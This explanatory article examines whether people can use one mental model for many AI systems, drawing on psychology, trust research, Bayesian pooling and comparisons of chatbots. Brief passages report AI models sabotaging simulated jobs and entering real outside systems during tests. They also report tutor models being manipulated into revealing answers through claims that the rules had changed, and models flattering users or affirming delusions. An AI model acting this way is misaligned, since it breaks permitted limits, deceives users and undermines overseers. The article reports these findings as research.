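# Whether Users Can Hold a Single Mental Model Across Many AI Systems

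## What is a mental model of an AI system?

A mental model of an AI system is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict what the system will do and where it will fail. Someone who lets a chatbot summarise a forty-page lease but works out the rent increase on paper is acting on such beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, and the person may never have put them into words.

The AI system is everything the user interacts with: a trained network, which engineers call the AI model, plus its provider's instructions, the tools it can use and the interface around it. Two products can run on the same AI model and still behave quite differently, for example because only one can search the web. Many people use several AI systems and bring to each new one what they learned from the others. Psychologists call this transfer, or negative transfer when it makes people worse at handling the new system. Whether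 one mental model can work for many systems depends a good deal on what mental models are like, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to predict events, so that a person can anticipate an action's result before choosing it. A model need not look like the thing it represents. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, a later paper on mental models and logic, Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts whose output matched the tides although nothing in it resembled the earth or the moon.

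Two groups independently revived the term "mental model" in the 1980s, as Turner and Sobolewska recount in *Mental Models, Magical Thinking, and Individual Differences* (2009). Philip Johnson-Laird used it for the temporary representation people form while they follow a description or draw a conclusion. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a 1983 volume, *Mental Models*, which collected research on people's longer-lasting knowledge of how things such as electric circuits work. An understanding of an AI system that a user keeps from week to week is a mental model in this second sense. Researchers never agreed on exactly what a mental model consists of, but *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) defines it broadly enough for most of them, as a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction.

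A mental model can be false and still guide what people do. Gentner describes Kempton's interviews with people about their home heating. Some thought the thermostat worked like a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others understood that it sets a target temperature while the furnace runs at a constant rate, which is how most household systems work. Records from real houses fit these two models. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others kept moving it up and down, which wastes a lot of fuel. People with the valve model compared the furnace to a gas pedal or a tap. Their mistake was apparently a case of negative transfer, since they applied a model that works for a tap to a thermostat.

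Smith and Collins (1983), in *Applied Cognitive Science*, reviewed the early research and concluded that people build their models of new systems by analogy with systems they already know. They also report Young's argument that ordinary calculator users have no picture of the machine's inner registers, but know which keys to press for which sum. Mental models of AI systems can also consist of this kind of practical knowledge. A person with no idea how a neural network works may know very well which requests tend to go badly.

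People can also hold two incompatible models of the same process. Gentner and Collins found novices who explained the drying of a towel in the sun and the drying of a puddle in completely different ways, and who saw no connection between the two. People may never notice such a conflict if each explanation comes up only in its own setting. This is mildly encouraging evidence that users can hold a separate model of each AI system, though the way people handle several similar gadgets is less encouraging.

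### People with several calculators

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), a chapter of the Gentner and Stevens volume, Donald Norman drew general conclusions about mental models from years of watching people use machines. He thought they were incomplete, and unstable in that people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while. He also wrote that they lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices.

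Norman drew part of his evidence from people using pocket calculators. He gave them arithmetic problems to solve on a simple four-function calculator, an "algebraic" one, or a "stack" calculator, on which the user presses an ENTER key to store numbers. He asked them to think aloud while they worked, and afterwards questioned them about their methods and how they understood the machine. All had reasonable experience with the type he tested them on. Most had also used several other calculators, and Norman reports that as a result they mixed up the features and were often unsure which belonged to which machine.

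Of the three types of calculator, only the four-function one needed clearing before each new problem, and clearing all of its registers took two presses of the CLEAR key. People cleared every machine anyway, pressing the key several times and giving explanations like "you never know". The habit worked on all the machines and spared people from remembering what each one needed, and Norman called it "a sensible simplification".

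Pressing CLEAR an extra time at the start of a problem was sensible because it took a fraction of a second and did no harm on any of the machines. In the middle of a problem, people hesitated to press it because they were unsure whether it would erase a number they still needed. A single rule for all chatbots, such as looking up every quotation before using it, has the same appeal, though following it takes minutes.

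Norman's evidence is observational. He does not report how many people he observed or how many errors they made, and he describes no comparison group of people who had used only one calculator, so some of the confusion may have been ordinary forgetting. The calculators also did the same thing every time someone pressed the same keys, whereas chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt.

### Trust, reliance and error

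A mental model matters because people act on it, and researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For an AI system, trust is the expectation that it will do what the user needs, and reliance is acting on its output. The two often go together, but not always. An office worker may trust a chatbot's translations but not use them because the employer forbids it. A student with a deadline minutes away may paste in the same chatbot's answer despite distrusting it.

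Calibration is the match between what a person expects of a system and how it performs. Someone who expects a translation app to get nineteen menus out of twenty right is well calibrated if it does. Lee and See add another property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution matters when a person uses several systems. Suppose one transcription service makes an error on every page and another makes one in every sentence. A user who trusts both about equally has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right for one of them.

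A failure mode is a characteristic way a system goes wrong. One chatbot may supply a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist, while another tends to agree with whatever the user has just said. The error boundary is the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. If an app that reads receipts handles printed totals but fails on handwritten ones, its error boundary runs between print and handwriting. Reading a handwritten 7 as a 1 would be its failure mode.

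*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formalizes a system's error boundary as a function that labels an input "true" if the system's output for it is correct and "false" if it is not. In its simplest form, the user's mental model is another function, which labels an input "true" if the user expects the system to get it right. This function can use only the features the user can see. Where the two functions disagree, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

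To study how people learn where an AI system fails, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which a system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they didn't use Marvin's advice. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that colour didn't matter. Her early model was too narrow, or "over-fitted". If she had distrusted Marvin on all small shapes, her model would have been "over-generalized".

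That was one system on one task, and its boundary was sharp and fixed. A chatbot's boundary is blurrier because the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow.

### General and system-specific models

A general model is one mental model applied to AI systems as a class, such as "chatbots write well and are careless with sources." A system-specific model describes one system, such as "this chatbot cites real articles but misreads their tables."

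People have different kinds of systems in mind when they think of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and asked what type of AI first comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, but 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and 7% mentioned images and videos. Two people who both say they distrust AI may therefore be thinking of quite different systems.

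In practice a user's expectations probably mix the general and the specific, and there is a simple way to write the mixture down. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, suppose that a person has several candidate models of a single AI agent and gives each some probability. The person's expectation that the agent will succeed is then

P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M),

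where the sum runs over the candidate models M. In their framework trust rises with this number, and trust is at the appropriate level when the number equals the agent's real chance of success.

Zahedi and colleagues wrote about one agent, but the formula also shows how experience with other systems could affect a user's expectations of a new one. A person opening an unfamiliar chatbot to ask about tax might think it 70% likely to resemble the good one she uses at work, which answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, and 30% likely to resemble a poor one on her phone, which is correct 60% of the time. Before the new chatbot has answered anything, she expects it to be right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 85%, of the time. The weights should shift as she sees its answers. Statisticians have a more rigorous version of this called partial pooling, which estimates each system's reliability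 from its own record and from the class it belongs to, weighted by how informative each is.

Lee and See report that a person's general readiness to trust other people matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. If the same holds for AI systems, a user's general mental model should have the most influence on the first day with a new system.

### Tasks, parts and separate systems

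Talk of "trusting AI" conflates three questions. The first is about one system on many tasks, such as whether a chatbot that wrote a good cover letter will also be good at checking a tax return. The second is about several parts of one machine. For example, a driver whose parking sensor keeps giving false alarms may start to ignore the lane warning in the same car. Researchers call it system-wide trust when a person treats several automated aids as one unit with one level of reliability, and component-specific trust when the person judges each aid by its own reliability. The third question is about separate AI systems, such as whether someone who catches Google's Gemini in a mistake then expects less of Anthropic's Claude. Spillover is a change in what people expect of one system caused by the behaviour of another.

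An answer to one of these questions may not apply to the others. A parking sensor and a lane warning in the same car share a maker and a dashboard, so trouble with one is at least some evidence about the other. A chatbot writes letters and does arithmetic in the same text box and the same confident prose, and nothing on the screen shows where its ability drops. Rival chatbots have different names and logos, which should help people tell them apart, but they look and sound so alike that the confusions Norman described would not be surprising.

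### How many chatbots people use

The question about separate systems is already a practical one for many Americans. Gottfried and colleagues asked US adults which of seven chatbots they "ever use", and 44% named ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and 49% of adults said they ever use a chatbot, so users average roughly 2.4 chatbots each.

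The figure is an estimate. The researchers asked everyone about ChatGPT but split the other six names between two halves of the sample, so they could calculate an average but not directly count the people who use two or more. They also asked people who had just said they use no chatbot, and any who then named one raised the average slightly. But if everyone who named ChatGPT (44%) or Gemini (24%) is among the 49% of adults who use chatbots, then at least 44 + 24 − 49 = 19% of adults use both, or nearly two in five chatbot users.

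Age affects whether people use chatbots more than how many they use. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the percentages of adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to about 150 for those under 50 and 55 for those aged 65 and over. But only about a quarter of the older group uses chatbots, so the older users, like the younger ones, average around two each.

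The seven names exclude other AI that people use, such as the AI summaries above search results, which 60% of adults read, and smart speakers, which 35% own. On the other hand, "ever" counts a chatbot that someone opens twice a year. Among chatbot users, 31% use chatbots less often than several times a week. Someone who divides so little use among two or three systems is in the position Norman described and is likely to forget the details of each between uses.

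## When would one mental model for many systems be accurate enough?

One mental model is accurate enough for several AI systems if the systems are nearly alike, or if their differences wouldn't change what the user does. How far to generalise from one system to another is a familiar problem in statistics, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out the harm from a wrong generalisation.

### Learning about one system from another

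*Multilevel linear models*, a textbook chapter by Gelman and Hill (2007), uses 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County has the highest average, but only two measurements. If analysts use each county's own average ("no pooling"), counties with few measurements will look more extreme than they probably are. If they use the state average for every county ("complete pooling"), they lose the differences between counties that they wanted to find. Partial pooling gives each county a weighted average of the two figures, with more weight on the county's own average when it has more measurements.

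Someone who has tried chatbot A but not chatbot B can reason in the same way. She starts with a class average, μ, the share of questions she expects a typical chatbot to get right. The variance ω² measures how unsure she is of that average, and τ² is the variance of individual chatbots around it. A handful of answers is also only a sample of what A can do. If a chatbot gets a share p of questions right, its score on n questions has sampling variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows.

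Before she has seen any of A's answers, her uncertainty about A is ω² + τ², because she could be wrong about chatbots in general and A could be an unusual one. The weight that A's own record deserves is this uncertainty divided by the uncertainty plus the noise:

w = (ω² + τ²) / (ω² + τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Her new estimate of A lies a fraction w of the way from the class average to A's record.

A poor record from A should also affect what she expects of B. It may mean that A is a bad chatbot, in which case she learns nothing about B, or that chatbots in general are worse than she thought. Her estimate of B should move ω²/(ω² + τ²) times as far as her estimate of A did, because that is the share of the change that reflects chatbots in general.

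Suppose she expects chatbots to get 80% of questions right, so p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose also that ω² and τ² are both 0.005, a standard deviation of about seven percentage points each. If A then gets 8 of 16 questions right, the noise is 0.16/16 = 0.01 and w is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Her estimate of A therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.65, halfway to the observed 0.50. Her estimate of B should fall half as far, to 0.725, even though B hasn't answered any questions.

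Suppose she is surer of the average but thinks chatbots differ a lot, with ω² = 0.001 and τ² = 0.009. The sum is the same, so A still falls to 0.65, but B should fall only a tenth as far, to 0.785.

Some spillover is therefore rational, and medical statisticians build it into trials. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* explains a method, developed by Thall and colleagues, for testing one treatment on several subtypes of a disease. Good results in one subtype raise expectations for the others. A user who thinks a little less of Gemini after ChatGPT makes a mistake may be reasoning well. If she lowers her opinion of both equally, she is treating them as copies of each other, which amounts to setting τ² to zero.

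Spillover should shrink with experience. Someone who has used a dozen chatbots has a good idea of the average, so ω² is small and one more bad chatbot changes little. Experience with B itself also reduces spillover. In the first example, if B had already answered 16 of 20 questions correctly, A's failures should lower the user's estimate of B only to about 0.76.

The same formula shows when a general model should get most of the weight. In the radon data, the statewide pattern is as informative as about five measurements from a county, so it is more informative than the county's own data when the county has fewer than five. In the chatbot example, the general model is as informative as 0.16/0.01 = 16 answers. A's record should get a weight of only 0.2 after four answers and 0.8 after 64. A person who opens a chatbot twice a year is right to rely mainly on what she knows about chatbots in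 general, provided that knowledge is reasonably accurate.

### Learning how much a class varies

The variance between systems, τ², is hard to estimate from only a few systems. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, shows this using the first 45 turns at bat of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, or 40%. Partial pooling lowered his estimate to 32%, which was closer to the roughly 35% he hit for the rest of the season. But even 18 players, far more than the number of chatbots most people have tried, left it unclear how much to pool. A player's own record might have deserved twice as much weight as the group's, or only a fifth as much.

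Still, people form ideas about how much the members of a class vary. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each holds only one colour, some all black and others all white. He then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest are black. That draw is informative only because he has learned that each bag holds a single colour. The paper calls this kind of knowledge an overhypothesis and presents a statistical model that learns both the overhypothesis and the contents of each bag from the same draws.

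In 1983, Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine visiting an island and meeting one member of the "Barratos" tribe, who was brown and obese. Participants concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. The model's estimates followed the same pattern after it was given data on 20 tribes in which members of each tribe had the same skin colour but differed in obesity.

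People can generalise readily about one property of a class and cautiously about another. A general model of AI systems can likewise be right about some properties and wrong about others. A user who has tried one chatbot might reasonably expect the next to write fluently, while keeping an open mind about whether it can read a table.

Kemp and colleagues also simulated which kind of experience best teaches that bags are uniform in colour, by dividing 64 marbles evenly among different numbers of uniform bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, their model predicted those two well but was uncertain about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no information about uniformity. Two from each of 32 bags worked best. They offered this as a prediction for experiments with children, and it is not a sound basis for a training plan for chatbot users. But it suggests that long experience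 with two chatbots is a poor guide to how much chatbots differ.

A version of the model also sorts categories into kinds and learns a separate pattern of variation for each kind. From two categories of solid objects and two of non-solid substances, it learned that solid things with the same name share a shape and that non-solid ones share a material. A user could likewise have one mental model for chatbots that search the web and another for those that don't. This takes less effort than having a separate model of each chatbot, and would be nearly as accurate if the chatbots within each kind were similar.

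### Transfer that depends on similarity

In the chatbot example, every pair of systems is equally similar. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied trust transfer that depends on similarity, but their experiments concern one robot on many tasks rather than several robots.

The researchers had 32 people watch a real household robot fetch objects and move around a room. The participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, and rated their trust for the same three tasks again. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same procedure with a simulated self-driving car, which parked and handled junctions in virtual reality.

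People transferred trust mostly between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, their trust ratings for an unseen task differed from their rating for a task they had just watched by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were of the same type and 1.78 points if they were not. Ratings for the other type did change, but by less. After seeing the car succeed, people extended their trust more readily to easier tasks, where the average gap was 1.25 points, than to harder ones, where it was 2.43. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

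Soh and colleagues then built models to predict these ratings. In the simplest model, each task is a point in a space, and the correlation between two tasks falls as the distance between them grows. When the robot succeeds or fails once at one task, the underlying expectation for that task changes, and the expectation for another task changes by that amount times the correlation between the two. The correlation plays the same role as ω²/(ω² + τ²) in partial pooling, but it can differ for each pair of tasks.

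For household tasks, Soh and colleagues' best all-round model predicted the trust of people not included in its training data with an average error of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that tracked a single level of trust for the robot had an error of 0.182, so accounting for similarity between tasks helped modestly. The best model combined Bayesian updating, the kind of reasoning behind partial pooling, with a neural network that could depart from it. Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is not purely Bayesian. Partial pooling is therefore a standard for judging people's expectations, but only a rough description of how they form them.

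Transfer is also only as accurate as the measure of similarity it relies on. Soh and colleagues described tasks to their models in words. After the robot had avoided obstacles, one model predicted high trust, 0.83 out of 1, in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". People could make a milder version of this mistake with chatbots, whose similar screens and prose are weak evidence that they fail on the same questions. Soh and colleagues left open whether trust transfers to a new but similar robot.

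### When a single model costs something

Inaccurate expectations do no harm if they lead to the same decisions as accurate ones. Suppose a person uses two systems equally often and would be right 75% of the time on her own. For each question she either accepts the system's answer or uses her own, and she can't tell which of a system's answers are wrong.

Suppose a user is right 75% of the time on her own and consults two systems equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. With a separate mental model of each, she accepts the better system's answers and uses her own judgment in place of the other's, so she is right (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5% of the time. With one averaged model, she expects both systems to be right 75% of the time and has no reason to treat them differently. Whether she accepts all their answers or none, she is right 75% of the time, so she gains nothing from having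 the better system.

If one system is right 90% of the time and another 80%, a user should accept answers from both. An averaged model that puts both at 85% is wrong about each, but this does no harm because she still accepts both. A single model misleads her when she should rely on one system but not the other.

When a person's accuracy lies between that of two systems she uses equally often, relying on one mental model for both lowers her accuracy by half the smaller gap between her and either system. In the first example both gaps are 15 points, which is the worst case for those two systems. A person who is right 62% of the time would lose only one point by accepting every answer, because the weaker system is almost as accurate as she is. Uneven use also reduces the loss. If the person in the first example used the 90% system nine times in ten, an averaged model would lower her accuracy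 by 1.5 points.

Whether one mental model is accurate enough can depend on the stakes. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, accepting a system's answer paid off on average only if the system was more than 80% accurate. A player who averaged two systems with accuracies of 90% and 75% would assume 82.5% for both and accept answers from either, losing an average of one cent each time she accepted the weaker system's answer. The same two systems might work equally well for suggesting films.

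Two systems can also be equally accurate overall and need separate models. Suppose half of a user's questions are arithmetic and half ask for quotations. System A gets 95% of the arithmetic and 65% of the quotations right, system B does the reverse, and the user gets 75% of each right on her own. With one averaged model, she would expect either system to be 80% accurate on both subjects, so she would accept every answer and be right 80% of the time. If she knew each system's error boundary, she could use the system only for its strong subject, answer the other questions herself, and be right 85% of the time.

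### Finding out which model a person holds

The most direct test is to show a person new questions and ask her to predict which ones each system will get right. Researchers can then score her predictions for system A twice, once against A's results and once against B's. If the predictions fit both equally well, she has shown no system-specific knowledge and may only know which questions are hard for any system. Even someone who predicts well may make bad decisions, because in a hurry she may accept an answer she would have predicted to be wrong.

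Asking people to state each system's accuracy as a percentage is quicker, but it doesn't show whether they know which tasks each system gets wrong. A user could correctly rate both systems in the arithmetic example at 80% without knowing which one to trust with a sum. Stated accuracy is more useful when researchers ask for it before and after one system fails. If a person lowers her estimate by 20 points for A, which failed, and by 5 points for B, which she hasn't tried, she is behaving as if ω² were a quarter of ω² + τ². Equal drops would suggest that she uses a single model for both systems.

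Measuring how people rely on AI does not always explain why they do so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found many different measures in use. Eight of the studies counted how often people agreed with the AI, although a person can agree because she reached the same answer herself. Final accuracy, another common measure, does not show how she reached her answer. Some researchers therefore record a decision before and after the advice, then count how often people who were wrong switch to a correct AI answer and how often people who were right resist an incorrect one. To detect a system-specific mental model, they would need to calculate these figures separately for each system.

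Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her. They split her losses into those from relying too much or too little overall and those from failing to distinguish when the AI is more likely to be right. With the 90% and 60% systems, a person could rely on AI at exactly the right overall rate but spread that reliance evenly over both. She would be right only 75% of the time, and under this framework the entire 7.5-point loss would come from failing to distinguish between the systems.

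A user who can't tell good answers from bad should accept every answer from a system that is 90% accurate and none from one that is 60% accurate. She would then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with about 77% if she accepted 90% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. By the same reasoning, a user who knows that one system is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate should accept every answer from both, so relying on them equally is not evidence that she has a single mental model for both.

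The ideal changes when people can combine the system's advice with their own evidence on each question. On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the system make independent errors, the ideal weight for the advice is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. That weight is about 0.4 for a system that is right 60% of the time and 3.2 for one that is right 96% of the time. The better system should get about eight times the weight, although it is right only 1.6 times as often.

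People's reliance doesn't seem to vary this steeply. In an experiment reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, since ignoring it was nearly the right thing to do, but got far less from the better aids than they could have. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, aided performance was also consistently below the optimum. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite evidence that people may keep depending on aids less than about 75% reliable when they would do better to ignore them. These findings concern single aids, but if people underuse good systems and overuse bad ones, they may treat two systems much alike even when they know which is better.

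Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. In robot experiments by Soh and colleagues, scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like those people had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. Ratings of chatbots also reflect more than accuracy. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used surveys in China and the United States to separate four dimensions of trust: emotional trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Someone might rate one chatbot above another because it is friendlier, while expecting both to make the same mistakes. Ratings also don't reliably predict use. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory concluded in 2026 that self-reported trust alone was not enough to predict how aviators use automation.

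A good experiment would therefore measure both whether participants can predict each system's mistakes and whether they accept its answers. It would also use systems that call for opposite decisions, such as the 90% and 60% accurate systems for people who are right 75% of the time. A participant who predicts the weaker system's mistakes but accepts its answers anyway has a system-specific model but isn't using it. A participant who can't predict those mistakes needs to learn how the systems differ before better habits will help.

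## How much do AI systems in use differ from one another?

AI systems from different developers differ a great deal in how they write and in what they do when they can't answer a question. But when they make mistakes, they often make the same ones. A single mental model of AI systems can therefore be right about which questions are likely to produce mistakes but wrong about which chatbots will decline to answer them. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who gave several AI models the same task. Few have compared the finished products, with the search tools and built-in instructions that users get.

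### Writing style

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could tell which chatbot had written a text. They sent the same prompts to five AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and had it name the source of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

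The researchers altered the texts to find out where the differences lay. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, so word choice accounts for much of the difference. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another AI model rephrased or translated the responses, which suggests that the content differs too. For instance, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude tended to give shorter, more direct ones.

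Each AI model was also fairly consistent. On a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap, two responses to the same prompt scored 0.66 on average if they came from the same model and 0.50 if they came from different ones. The classifier had more trouble telling apart models from the same family. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

None of this shows that users can tell the systems apart. The classifier was trained solely to identify the source of a response, using 50,000 labelled responses to identical prompts. A user reads far fewer responses, usually asks each chatbot different questions, and has little reason to study word choice when the product's name is on the screen. In a test with four smaller AI models, the classifier reached only about 40% accuracy after training on ten texts, compared with 96% after full training.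 Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they notice such differences. Even if a user can recognise Claude's prose, that does not tell them which of its statements to check.

### Declining and guessing

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that the two companies' models differed greatly in how they handled facts they were unsure of. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's factual tests. One of these tests asked for facts about real people, such as their birth dates or doctoral advisors, with web search switched off. The Claude models gave very few wrong answers in this test but often declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined only about a tenth as often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the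 Claude models, but also more wrong ones.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how declining to answer and answering readily can each go wrong. Asked for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century sculptor, Opus 4 declined for lack of reliable information, while o3 produced a biography that OpenAI judged correct. Another question asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet Asa Benveniste. o3 assumed there were allegations, and both Claude models declined to answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are also OpenAI models, corrected the premise, so a user could not have predicted the response from the developer's name alone.

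A second test used short factual questions, again without web search. The ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so a user could have trusted an answer from any of the three about equally. But the two Claude models declined to answer more often than o3 did, and a user accustomed to that might assume an answer from o3 was sound because o3 had not declined.

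The habit also varied within one system. Sonnet 4 declined 33% of the history questions and 81% of those about music.

Systems with similar scores can fail in different ways. OpenAI instructed several AI models to act as maths tutors who guide students without giving away the solution, then tried to talk them into revealing it. o3 and Sonnet 4 performed best. Sonnet 4 usually held to its instructions when the user invoked a programme director or an urgent exam, but it was more likely to give way when the user claimed that the rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. A teacher who knew which tricks students used on one of these tutors would therefore have looked for the wrong ones with the other.

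OpenAI made its tests deliberately hard and warned that they were not exact comparisons. The models it tested are also old now. Newer tests still show large differences in how often models guess, although the developers now rank differently.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics. Their main score runs from −100 to 100, with points added for right answers, points deducted for wrong ones and no penalty for refusing. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with just 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, attributed Anthropic's lead to a low rate of wrong answers, whereas OpenAI and xAI ranked high mainly because their models got more questions right.

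In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest main score, at 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the share of the questions a system did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

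Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be estimated from its other two figures. It got 79% of the questions right, and right answers minus wrong ones come to 67%, so it got about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. Someone who switches from Gemini 4 to Fable 5.2 gets the system with the best record for right answers, but can no longer expect it to decline when it doesn't know the answer. A low hallucination rate isn't a sign of wide knowledge either, since the third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

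Serious misconduct is harder to compare. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran AI models from six developers through simulated jobs and found widely differing rates of behaviour such as sabotage. They warned against ranking the models, because they had searched for scenarios that made particular ones fail. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their AI models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic published its own account, while CNN and The Indian Express reported the other two cases. Three cases are weak evidence about which developer's models are most prone to this, but they are a good reason not to think of it as one company's problem.

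### Checking a partner's work

AI models also differ in how they treat one another's work, which matters when they work in teams. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) measured this with an escape-room game. Three copies of one AI model play with a scripted partner whose reliability Chen controls. Each player holds one part of a four-part password and can spend a coin to check another player's part. Checking too little and checking too much are both dangerous, because a player who submits a wrong password is eliminated, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a player at random.

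Chen first counted how often each AI model checked when it had no memory of earlier games, then gave it that memory and a partner who was always right. The four more capable models, which were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. GPT-5.4-mini cut back only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all, from 6.2 checks to 5.7. On this trait, Google's larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more like Anthropic's models than like the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

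The four capable models no longer behaved alike when the partner made a mistake in the first game. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that partner, up from 7% without history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at the partner, an even split across the four parts of the password. They checked the whole team, including players that had made no mistakes.

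Someone who had watched GPT-5.1 play this game could have predicted that Opus 4.6 would relax with a reliable partner, but would have been wrong about how it reacted to a failure. These results come from one artificial game, with only five runs per AI model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. They are better evidence that the models differ than of how any of them would behave in an office.

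### The setup around the AI model

An AI model can perform very differently depending on the instructions and tools around it. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. That gap is larger than many between rival products, and a user who knew only the model's name could not have predicted it.

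Web search can make just as much difference. In the 2025 factual tests, OpenAI found that all the models did extremely well once they could browse. Someone whose chatbot looked things up would have found it much harder to see the contrast between Claude's refusals and o3's guesses. Other settings matter less. On the late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 77%, 78% or 79%, depending on the effort setting the testers chose.

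An AI model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API, which other software uses to send requests to an AI model. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

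ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. The gap between the models was wider through the API, so testing only the API would have exaggerated the difference users saw on the website.

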